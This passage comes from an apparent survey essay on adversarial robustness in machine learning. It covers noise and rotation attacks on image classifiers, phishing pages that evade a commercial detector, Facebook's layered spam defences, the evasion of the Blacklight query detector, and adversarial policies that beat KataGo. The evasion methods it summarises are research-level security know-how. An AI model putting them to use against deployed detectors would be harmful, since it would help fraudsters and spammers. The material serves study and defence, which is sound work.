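If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error rate is 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise has a typical length of $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 39. A model that classifies 99% of the noisy pictures correctly therefore fails on a well-chosen change about 170 times shorter than the noise. Spread evenly over the picture, that change would move each colour value by about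 0.15 of a step on the scale from 0 to 255.

Reducing the error rate moves the boundary away very slowly.

| Error rate in noise of 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.001% | 0.43 |
| about 3 in 10 million | 0.50 |

A developer would have to make the error rate about 35,000 times smaller to roughly double the distance to the nearest error, from 0.23 to 0.5. An attacker would still need to move each value by only a third of a step. Ford and colleagues estimate that a model would need an error rate below $10^{-15}$ in much stronger noise of 0.6 to keep errors more than 5 away. ImageNet pictures still look almost unchanged at that distance.

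Real networks don't have flat boundaries. For a boundary of any shape, Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to limit the distance to the nearest error, measured from a typical noisy copy of the picture instead of the clean one used in the formula above. If a model gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong, and $\mu$ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. A flat boundary reaches this limit.

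The theorem doesn't limit how far the clean picture can be from the nearest error. If a model errs only on the 1% of noisy copies farthest from the clean picture, for example, the clean picture is about 39 away from any error. But noise of this kind varies so little in length that the median noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, which is within the limit of 0.23.

Only experiments can therefore show whether clean pictures have errors close by. For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the model made errors 1% of the time. They then looked for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps and pulls the picture back whenever it leaves the permitted range. They tested several networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For most pictures, the distance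 to the nearest error was close to what a flat boundary would predict. The network with adversarial training deviated most from this prediction, with errors farther away than predicted.

The prediction is less accurate for individual pictures. With noise of 0.08, one ImageNet model labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But when the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, which the model labelled "indri", a kind of lemur.

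Madry's digit classifier, which had failed on random lines, did not fit the pattern at all. It resists computed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, yet Gaussian noise of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. When random pixels were turned black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary model. This is probably because it had learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding at the halfway point removes every change of up to 0.3, but Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and at this strength it pushes about one pixel in twenty past that point.

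### What the noise relation means for the order of work

Supporters of the simple-first view can draw a test for defences from these results. If a defence is supposed to move the boundary away but leaves the error rate in noise unchanged, something is probably wrong, and counting errors in noise takes no skill. Ford and colleagues tried this on several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input. None of them improved accuracy in noise.

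They go further and write that models will not be robust in the worst case until they are perfectly robust to average corruptions. This is too strong as a general rule for clean pictures, because the digit classifier resisted many attacks within its limit but did badly in noise. It better describes the photograph classifiers, whose boundaries were almost flat near the pictures tested.

The same numbers make improving robustness to noise an unpromising way to defend against an expert. With noise of 0.1, an error distance of 0.5 corresponds to one error in about 3.5 million noisy copies of a picture, and models had far higher error rates. One CIFAR-10 network trained on noise of 0.1 still misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies for about 40% of the test pictures. Another, trained on noise of 0.15, was right on 99.9% of noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.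 Learning to handle noise was an unsolved problem, so requiring a solution first could have delayed work on attacks for a long time.

Training against either noise or small computed changes improved resistance to both. Adversarial training raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on images with shot noise, the graininess caused by the discrete nature of light, from 59.3% to 82.8%. Training on Gaussian noise raised it to 91.8%. It also improved resistance to small computed changes, but by less than adversarial training did.

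### Rotations and shifts

Noise and small adversarial changes both add numbers to pixel values, which may be why progress on one carries over to the other. Rotating a picture, by contrast, changes most of its pixel values but hardly changes its content.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size. They compared several ways of choosing the rotation and shift. The simplest was to pick them at random, either once, or ten times and keeping the worst result. A grid search tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis. A gradient search took 200 steps towards higher loss from a random starting point.

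| Accuracy of ordinary networks | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Gradient search, the most technically demanding attack, was one of the weakest. On both sets of photographs, it did about as well as a single random guess, and ten random guesses beat it in every case. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss, which rises and falls many times as the angle and shift vary. A search that always moves uphill therefore stops at a low peak near its starting point. An attacker who is changing 150,528 pixel values can usually find a way to keep increasing the loss, but this attack can adjust only three numbers, the angle and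 the horizontal and vertical shifts.

Trying ten random changes to a picture requires no knowledge of the model beyond its answers, so it counts as a simple attack. The results also show that some pictures are more easily misclassified than others. If every CIFAR-10 picture had the same 60.9% chance of being classified correctly after a random change, fewer than 1% would be classified correctly after all ten, but 20.1% were.

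The table gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Anyone can rotate a photograph, and a test limited to small pixel changes would have missed the problem. But a tester who tried one random rotation per picture would have reported 60.9% accuracy for a network whose worst-case accuracy was at most 2.8%. A tester who relied on gradients would have been just as wrong. The worst-case view requires the strongest available attack, which in this setting was an exhaustive search.

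Adversarial training with an $l_\infty$ limit did not solve the problem. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy under grid search from 2.8% to 6.0%, but lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 92.6% to 80.2%. On MNIST it reduced accuracy under grid search from 26.0% to 1.2%. When the attacker combined rotations with small pixel changes, the losses in accuracy roughly added up, which suggests that the two weaknesses are largely separate.

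The obvious remedy is to train on randomly rotated and shifted pictures. This worked well on digits and fairly well on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under grid search rose to 58.9%. On ImageNet, the same measure rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on unchanged pictures fell by ten percentage points.

Engstrom and colleagues got better results with a small change to the training. They randomly altered each picture in ten ways and trained on the version with the highest loss, which amounts to adversarial training with a very crude attack.

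| ImageNet network | Unchanged pictures | One random change | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Trained on random changes | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Trained on the worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Training against the worst of ten random changes also gave the best accuracy on random changes, the simple failure. A team that put off all worst-case methods until it had dealt with random rotations would have missed a better way to fix them. This training took about six times as much computation. Taking a vote over the network's predictions on several randomly changed copies of each input raised worst-case accuracy further, to 56% on ImageNet and 82% on CIFAR-10.

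### Fog, contrast and the cost of resisting noise

Training that makes a network more robust to noise can make it less robust to other corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55.3% accurate on the strongest contrast corruption, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. In the strongest fog, the adversarially trained network was 44.2% accurate and the ordinary one was 76.6% accurate. A network trained on random noise was less accurate than both, at 38.0% in the strongest fog and 19.4% on the strongest contrast corruption.

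Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tried to explain this by spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes, and high frequencies are fine detail. Random noise contains all frequencies equally, so it has proportionally more fine detail than a natural photograph. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues proposed that both kinds of training teach a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns, which protects it from noise but leaves it vulnerable to fog.

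They tested this by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The two specially trained networks did much better than it at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the lowest. When they added noise containing only very low frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five strengths of each corruption. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of ordinary image edits to the training images. Its designers tuned it for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast edits to keep the test fair. The mCE here compares each network with the ordinary network instead of AlexNet.

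| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | All corruptions | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 68% | 90% | 82% | 77% | 100% |
| Random noise | 94% | 92% | 72% | 57% | 83% | 98% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 83% | 73% | 77% | 81% | 108% |
| AutoAugment | 97% | 78% | 95% | 95% | 86% | 64% |

Adversarial training improved the average accuracy but worsened the mCE. The mCE averages ratios of error rates, so new errors count for more on corruptions that the ordinary network handled well. In fog the error rate rose from 10% to 27%, a ratio of 2.7. On shot noise it fell by almost as many points, from 32% to 17%, but the resulting ratio of about 0.5 offsets less than a third of the increase from fog. Whether adversarial training helps with simple failures therefore depends partly on the score used, and even more on whether a product will encounter more noise or more fog.

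AutoAugment beat ordinary training on every corruption but one. The trade-off therefore comes from particular training methods, and more varied edits can largely avoid it. But variety helps much more against some unseen corruptions than others. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained networks on all the corruptions they could except the one used for the test. Accuracy on unseen impulse noise rose from 54% to 90%, probably because the network had seen similar kinds of noise. Accuracy on unseen fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

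Frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog and trained a network on it, but the network's accuracy in the strongest fog fell from 74% to 46% instead of rising. They suspect networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns, because natural pictures carry most of their information in the broad patterns.

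Filtering out fine detail does not stop an attacker either. The changes an attacker computes to fool an ordinary network contain a lot of high frequencies, and several failed defences used JPEG compression to remove them. But the network is also weak at most lower frequencies, so an attacker can use those instead. After adversarial training, the computed changes moved towards low frequencies. A single strong wave pattern, added without any knowledge of the model, pushed error rates on ImageNet above 90% while people could still recognise the pictures.

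Newer models may not share the same weaknesses. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) used a network's gradients to measure its sensitivity to each frequency, and found that the pattern depended on the dataset, the training method and the design of the network. They also changed the pattern during training, which improved accuracy on robustness tests. A developer who wants to know whether making a model resistant to attacks reduces its accuracy in fog therefore has to measure both on that model.

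### Fragile clues

The dispute over which should come first also depends on why models fail. If the errors come from imperfect training, they might disappear as models improve, without special effort. But higher accuracy alone won't help if models fail because they rely on clues that are fragile even though they predict the right answer.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that are highly predictive but that people can't interpret and small changes can destroy. Yin and colleagues found something similar when they trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures from which they had removed all but the finest detail. The pictures looked almost blank to a person, but the networks got about 50% of them right.

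In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues. One was by Justin Gilmer, lead author of the 2018 proposal, and Dan Hendrycks, who had built the corruption benchmark. They argued that non-robust features were a special case of a problem already known from research on changed test conditions, in which models rely on superficial patterns and fail when those patterns change. In their view, an attacker merely looks for the worst such change. They wanted researchers to stop concentrating on tiny gradient-based changes and to build harder and more varied tests.

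They cited the fall from 85.7% to 55.3% as evidence that adversarial training can do harm. They described it as a result for fog, but Ford and colleagues measured it for contrast. The error does not affect their argument, because the fall in the strongest fog was slightly larger. Gilmer was also an author of both papers that reported the trade-off, so the comment did not add independent support.

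In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that models should withstand a much wider range of changes, of which small $l_p$ changes are only a small part. They disagreed about how familiar their explanation was. They replied that most researchers had seen sensitivity to noise as a defect that would disappear as models improved, while their own results suggested that models fail because they have learned something useful.

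*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructed adversarial examples that come from faults in the classifier rather than from predictive patterns in the data. Adversarial examples can therefore have either cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a third cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

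Gilmer and Hendrycks make a good case for testing more kinds of change, but researchers can do that and still search for the worst one. Engstrom's rotations were the kind of natural change Gilmer and Hendrycks had in mind, and it took a search of 775 combinations to show how badly the CIFAR-10 network handled them.

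## Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

Researchers made the noisy and rotated pictures themselves, so those tests show how a classifier can fail but not what attackers do. Phishing gives evidence about attackers with something to gain. A phishing page imitates a company's website, usually to steal passwords, and its maker has to get it past detectors that use machine learning. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines pages that confused one such detector in July 2022.

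The detector is a commercial product that combines several image classifiers. They recognise logos, compare a page's appearance with that of real sites and look for forms. The detector scores how likely each page is to be phishing, and blocks or allows the page based on that score. If the score is inconclusive, it sends the page to a human analyst.

Apruzzese and colleagues limited their search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often that month. The detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain, out of hundreds of thousands. Two of the researchers looked through these for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after about 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 or so that they checked differed greatly from the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo. Unfamiliar pages therefore confused the detector about 45 times as often as suspected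 evasion did.

The researchers then counted the tactics on the 100 pages. The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
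| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Many of these edits stop software from reading the text in a picture, a trick phishers have used for decades. One page asked for a password but spelled it "Passwrd". Anyone with an image editor could have made these changes, so they count as simple attacks.

### Which pages the log left out

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove how the pages were made. A page would look the same whether a phisher guessed how much to blur a logo or used an algorithm to find the right amount. They argue that phishers have little reason to put resources into anything more complicated, because simple edits work. Some of the pages may not be deliberate evasion, since careless copying can also blur or stretch a logo.

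The choice of pages is a bigger problem. Analysts never saw the phishing pages that the detector classified as legitimate with high confidence, so the sample excludes the most successful attacks.

| What the detector does | 900 pages with simple edits | 100 pages with optimised changes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the page | 675 | 15 |
| Sends it to an analyst | 180 | 5 |
| Confidently allows it | 45 | 80 |

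Only 5 of the 185 pages that reach analysts (about 3%) come from optimised attacks, but these attacks account for 80 of the 125 pages that the detector allows (64%). Selecting suspicious pages by eye may have made this underrepresentation of optimised attacks worse, because small computed changes are designed to be hard to see.

Checking a random sample of all pages, including those the detector allows, would avoid this bias. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, recommend that companies regularly have people carefully label a random sample of inputs, which puts an upper limit on how common attacks are. If a sample of 300 pages contained no phishing that the detector had missed, the company could be 95% confident that such pages made up less than 1% of the total, because $0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$. The analysts would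 only have to recognise phishing, not work out how someone made the page. But 1% of several hundred thousand pages is several thousand, so a useful audit would need a much larger sample.

Public records are also inconclusive. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched it, they got 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning". But victims can report only the attacks they notice, and a company may prefer not to publicise a successful one.

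### From common tactics to research priorities

The log is good evidence that simple edits can make a commercial detector's output uncertain. Whether researchers should study these edits first also depends on what phishers would do if the edits stopped working.

A phisher who wants to save effort will use the easiest method that works. If detectors could recognize blurred logos, he would probably try cropping before he hired someone to compute a perturbation. A company therefore has good reason to deal with the simple tactics, and to deal with many of them together, since phishers can easily switch. But the popularity of these tactics shows only that they still work often enough to be worth using, not how well a detector that handled all of them would resist an expert. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models for now, but they expect computed attacks to eventually become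 the easiest way in if companies improve only their ordinary security and the accuracy of their models.

An attacker can also use advanced methods without understanding them. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes two fraudsters who got past the facial recognition in a Chinese tax system in 2018. They found photos of other people, animated them with a deepfake app, and fed the result into the software through a modified phone that bypassed the camera. Apparently they could try as often as they liked. The fraudsters obtained $77 million through fake invoices, according to Raff and colleagues.

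The fraudsters did not need gradients, but they benefited from years of research on generating faces. Once someone turns a difficult technique into an app, people without expertise can use it, so a count of the methods attackers used in 2022 poorly predicts what they will use later. This is a reason to study sophisticated attacks before they become common.

However, preparing for sophisticated attackers does not always stop simple ones. In a 2020 malware contest that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, the winning detector had a layer to recognise attackers who query it repeatedly. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. But the winning attackers used a well-known trick, hiding each of their 50 malicious programs inside another program, and got all of them past every detector.

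Security companies have their own reasons for giving computed attacks low priority. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said on Twitter in July 2022 that building a tool that produces varied malware with no obvious common mark takes more effort than computing the change. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale.

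Battista Biggio, a leading researcher on attacks against machine learning, replied that his group had never claimed to defeat a whole product. They wanted to show that some designs, such as neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, were much less secure than others. He also suggested letting an algorithm search combinations of realistic changes to a file to find weaknesses that nobody had thought of.

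Apruzzese and colleagues think both men had a point, because they had different attackers in mind. Berlin meant large-scale attacks, which leave patterns that a company can spot, while researchers often study attackers who try to stay unnoticed. Biggio's suggestion would also suit the phishing detector. Its developers could search for the combination of blurring, cropping and stretching that fools it most often, which would be an optimised attack made only of simple edits.

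### Four layers of defence at Facebook

Many papers on optimised attacks assume that the attacker can send a model as many inputs as he likes and learn from every output. Facebook's defence against spam makes this difficult. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, describe four layers of defence, and a spammer has to get past all of them.

| Layer | What it checks | What it is meant to catch |
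|---|---|---|
| Automation | Whether a program is performing the action | Scripts and bots |
| Access | Whether the user obtained the account and its permissions honestly | Fake and stolen accounts |
| Activity | Whether the account behaves like an ordinary user | Spam and fake engagement |
| Application | Whether the content itself breaks the rules | Nudity and hate speech |

The classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the application layer. To query one repeatedly, an attacker must first get past the automation layer, which blocks rapid series of requests. Even if he slows down, he learns little, because Facebook does not tell him which layer caught him. It may ban him, remove the post, test whether he is human, or wait, and it may respond differently to the same post at another time. If the access layer flags an account as suspicious but the evidence is too weak to justify blocking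 it, the activity layer can limit how often that account may act.

Even a small risk of a ban adds up over many queries. In tests by Eykholt and colleagues, Square Attack, an optimised attack that uses only a model's answers, needed 63 queries on average to cause an error in a classifier of small photographs. If each query carried an independent 5% risk of a ban, the attacker's chance of completing all 63 without a ban would be $0.95^{63}$, or about 4%.

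The activity layer works because most spammers earn almost nothing from a single post and have to post far more than ordinary users do. A spammer who posts rarely and imitates a normal user may get through, but Apruzzese and colleagues consider this acceptable because the effort is seldom profitable. That argument doesn't apply to someone who needs only one post, such as the harasser with a compromising picture in Gilmer's example. Against him, Facebook has to rely more on the classifier in the last layer. The account of the four layers doesn't include figures for how many attacks each one stops.

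### Choosing threats by cost

Apruzzese and colleagues propose a general rule for deciding which threats to counter. The designer of a system first estimates roughly how likely an attack is by comparing what the attacker would gain with the resources the attack would take, including time and expertise. The designer then simulates the attack to see how much damage it would do. The risk is higher the more likely and damaging the attack is. Finally, the designer compares the risk with the cost of a countermeasure, which is worth having if it is cheap and the risk is high, but not if it is expensive and the risk is low. The cases in between need judgement.

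This rule ranks threats by expected harm, so it doesn't always put simple attacks first. A blurred logo is easy to make and therefore likely, but a difficult attack on a bank may also be likely because the reward is large. The rule also depends on research into strong attacks, because nobody can simulate an attack until someone has worked out how to carry it out.

The ranking may also differ from one company to another. If criminals get ransomware past a detector and the customer pays to recover its files, the detector's developer may lose almost nothing, because its contract usually protects it. Apruzzese and colleagues use this example to show that the attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. A developer weighing only its own costs could reasonably ignore a threat that its customer considers serious.

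Raff and colleagues judge robust models by a break-even calculation like Goodfellow's, but assume a nearly perfect defence. In their version, every attack beats the ordinary model, and the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than clean ones. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy on clean inputs, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that attackers supply. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

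$$z = pA.$$

Even a robust model with 95% accuracy may lose at most 0.95 percentage points when attacks make up 1% of inputs. Raff and colleagues add that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and conclude that most companies should not build a robust model.

Raff and colleagues accept that a successful attack can do more harm than an ordinary error, and give the example of a bank loan. A bank can often recover money that it lent by mistake, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If an error under attack costs $r$ times as much as an ordinary one, their model gives

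$$z = \frac{rpA}{1-p+rp}.$$

For $r = 10$, the permitted loss in accuracy rises from 0.95 points to 8.7. A robust model that is only about 86% accurate would then be worth having, not counting the cost of training it.

Real defences are less effective than those in this model. Eykholt and colleagues trained two versions of a small classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested them with projected gradient descent.

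| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial | 82.6% | 51.6% |

With these figures, adversarial training is worthwhile only when attackers supply more than 17.5% of the inputs, or more than about 2% if a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error. A log of uncertain pages doesn't measure how common attacks are or how much harm they do.

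### Defences outside the model

A company can train its model on blurred logos or on changes computed to fool it. It can also change the system around the model, which may stop both kinds of attacker.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) after testing deployed systems with millions of users. The team, including Ivan Evtimov, who had earlier worked on the computed stickers for stop signs, had full access to the systems. They found that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than computed ones and "just as hard to defend against". The weakness was often in the code that combined several models' outputs, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed it. The paper does not name the systems or give attack rates, so its findings are hard to check.

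Even attackers with complete knowledge of a system seldom succeeded on their first try. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs, much as a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. They also prefer adding separate checks in front of the model to changing the model itself. Replacing a model can take a long time because other software often depends on its old outputs, but engineers can add a check as soon as they learn of a new attack.

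Some of the measures Raff and colleagues propose don't involve machine learning. A company can require a credit card or a cryptographic key before it lets anyone use a model, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. For the Chinese tax system, they recommend registering people in person and giving them a key to prove their identity. That would have made it much harder to use a stolen face, whether the attacker used a deepfake app or an algorithm that computed the perfect image.

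Defences of this kind need strong tests too. Eykholt and colleagues tested Blacklight, a program that looks for suspiciously similar queries, by having it compare each new query with the previous 50. Square Attack eventually fooled the adversarially trained classifier in all 100 trials without Blacklight, but in only 13 with it.

The researchers then let the attacker send harmless pictures between his attempts. With 35 rounds of these between attempts, his successes rose to 23 out of 100, and with longer gaps nearly every attack succeeded. The detector still makes the attacker send many more queries and guess how long the gaps should be. But a company that had tested only the original attack would have thought its system much safer than it was.

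Blacklight also can't detect an attacker who experiments elsewhere. Researchers at Silent Break Security found that the email security company Proofpoint included its spam detector's scores in message headers. They sent many emails, used the scores to train a copy of the detector, and then used the copy to design messages that got past the original. Removing the scores from the headers would have made this attack harder, but an attacker who already has a copy may need to send only the finished message.

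Raff and colleagues accept that some products need a robust model, including antivirus software, because anyone can buy a copy and study it. Researchers who did this with a Cylance product found text that, when added to malicious files, made its detector classify them as harmless. Robust machine learning was one of the few practical remedies. Raff and colleagues also recommend that banks, governments and companies that supply models for other companies' products assess the risk and make their most exposed models more robust.

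Raff and colleagues do not want their advice to companies to discourage research on attacks. They argue that even if no real attack ever took place, explaining why a harmless-looking change can alter a model's answer would still have scientific value, because it would show what the model has learned. In the version of their paper published in 2025, they separate this laboratory work from research meant for real products. For product research, they want new benchmarks with more realistic attackers, and they note that researchers have no readily available way to test a defence as part of a whole system.

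## Go programs that lose to a simple strategy

Programs that play the board game Go have a simple failure that is much harder to find than a phishing detector's failure on blurred logos. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying all its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

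KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu released in 2019. It learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program can also look ahead before it moves, by an amount measured in visits. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo plays like a weak professional when it doesn't look ahead, and better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

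### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They let themselves run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but not use its weights or gradients.

The attacking program learned much as KataGo did, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It began with random settings and would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later they gave KataGo more visits.

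An ordinary Go program looks ahead by assuming that its opponent would choose moves as it does. The attacking program instead draws the opponent's replies from KataGo's own network. At its own turns, it explores the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)}.$$

$\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions the program has examined after move $c$, and $\pi(c)$ is the probability its network gives to $c$. $N$ and $n(c)$ measure how much the program has already searched the current position and $c$, respectively, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it favors moves it has barely explored.

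### A dispute about scoring

The first program trained in this way won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early.

A game ends when both players pass. In a typical game, KataGo had surrounded most of the board, but a few opposing stones remained inside its area. Human players would normally agree that these stones were dead and remove them before counting. The computer rules used in the test don't include this step, so KataGo got no points for the area and lost.

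Some people suspected that KataGo passed because its developer had set it up to play by human customs. If so, the exploit would depend on a scoring rule and would not show that KataGo played badly. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off all options for human-like play, and that KataGo had trained on the computer rules used in these games more than on any other set. In 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, although its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

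The reply shows that KataGo made a real mistake under the rules it was using, but the exploit was narrow. It stopped working when KataGo had 32 visits per move, and a human opponent would have accepted that KataGo was ahead.

The researchers then banned KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacking program lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the ban also kept KataGo from passing in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones, and another program learned to set up these standoffs and win.

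### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the version of KataGo that could not pass early. The new program exploited a different weakness, which the original KataGo also had and which did not depend on the scoring method.

The attacking program first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The attacking program then slowly surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which even someone who has played for a few months might see. But its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% until very late, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

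| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacking program | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure is uncertain, since 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%. But 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, so looking further ahead is not a practical defence. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost, it did not find the right move even with a billion visits.

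Training the attacking program took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The program still plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked among beginners on a public server. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness.

Wu's explanation is that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone along a group. In a ring, the information can come back to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties again. For example, if a ring has 3 liberties and the network counts them four times, the ring seems to have 12 and looks safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they broke a ring by changing a single stone. This hardly affected the true state of the game, but many versions of KataGo evaluated it very differently.

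### People learn the method

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the attacking program's games and learned to build the trap without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional given that advantage would almost never lose. The researchers' collection of his matches, *Human games*, includes wins against KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, with 100,000 visits each. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

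Learning the method is "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult," Pelrine said, according to TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*. Other players have used it against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. By early 2023, a middling amateur had reported using it successfully.

Researchers therefore discovered the attack through optimisation, but it became simple once people learned to carry it out by hand. The tape on McAfee's speed limit sign had a similar history.

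### Whether simple tests would have been enough

Wang and colleagues also tried four hand-written strategies inspired by their trained program's play. One made random moves, another made random moves along the edge of the board, a third played in a spiral and the fourth mirrored KataGo's moves. The edge strategy won 45% of its games when KataGo played black without search, but none worked well once KataGo had at least four visits per move. Someone who tested KataGo only with these strategies would have concluded that a little search made it safe.

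Ordinary use of Go programs did reveal other elementary failures. For example, programs often misjudge whether stones will escape a ladder, a chase across the board that beginners learn early. Wu therefore added separate code to KataGo to work this out. Developers can find and fix failures like this without an optimised attack.

People had already noticed that Go programs misjudge rings. In February 2023, Wu wrote in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that he had tested other Go programs for the problem when it "was first found, in like 2020 or 2021", and that they had it too. Wang and colleagues did not know this when they trained their program, though they list the weakness among the known failures of Go programs. But rings are rare in normal games, and nobody knew that a player could reliably produce one and win with it.

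People had therefore already seen the failure in ordinary play, but the elaborate search showed how serious it was by finding a way to cause it in almost every game. A strong player who knew of the misjudgement in 2021 might have worked out by hand how to exploit it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had done so before them. Go is thus a counterexample to the idea that simple tests will always reveal how important a simple failure is, although supporters of the simple-first view could fairly reply that someone should have followed up the earlier sightings.

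### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu began about 0.08% of KataGo's training games at hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attack won none of its 400 games against a new version that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacking program further, with about half the compute of its original training. It won 47% of its games against the new KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

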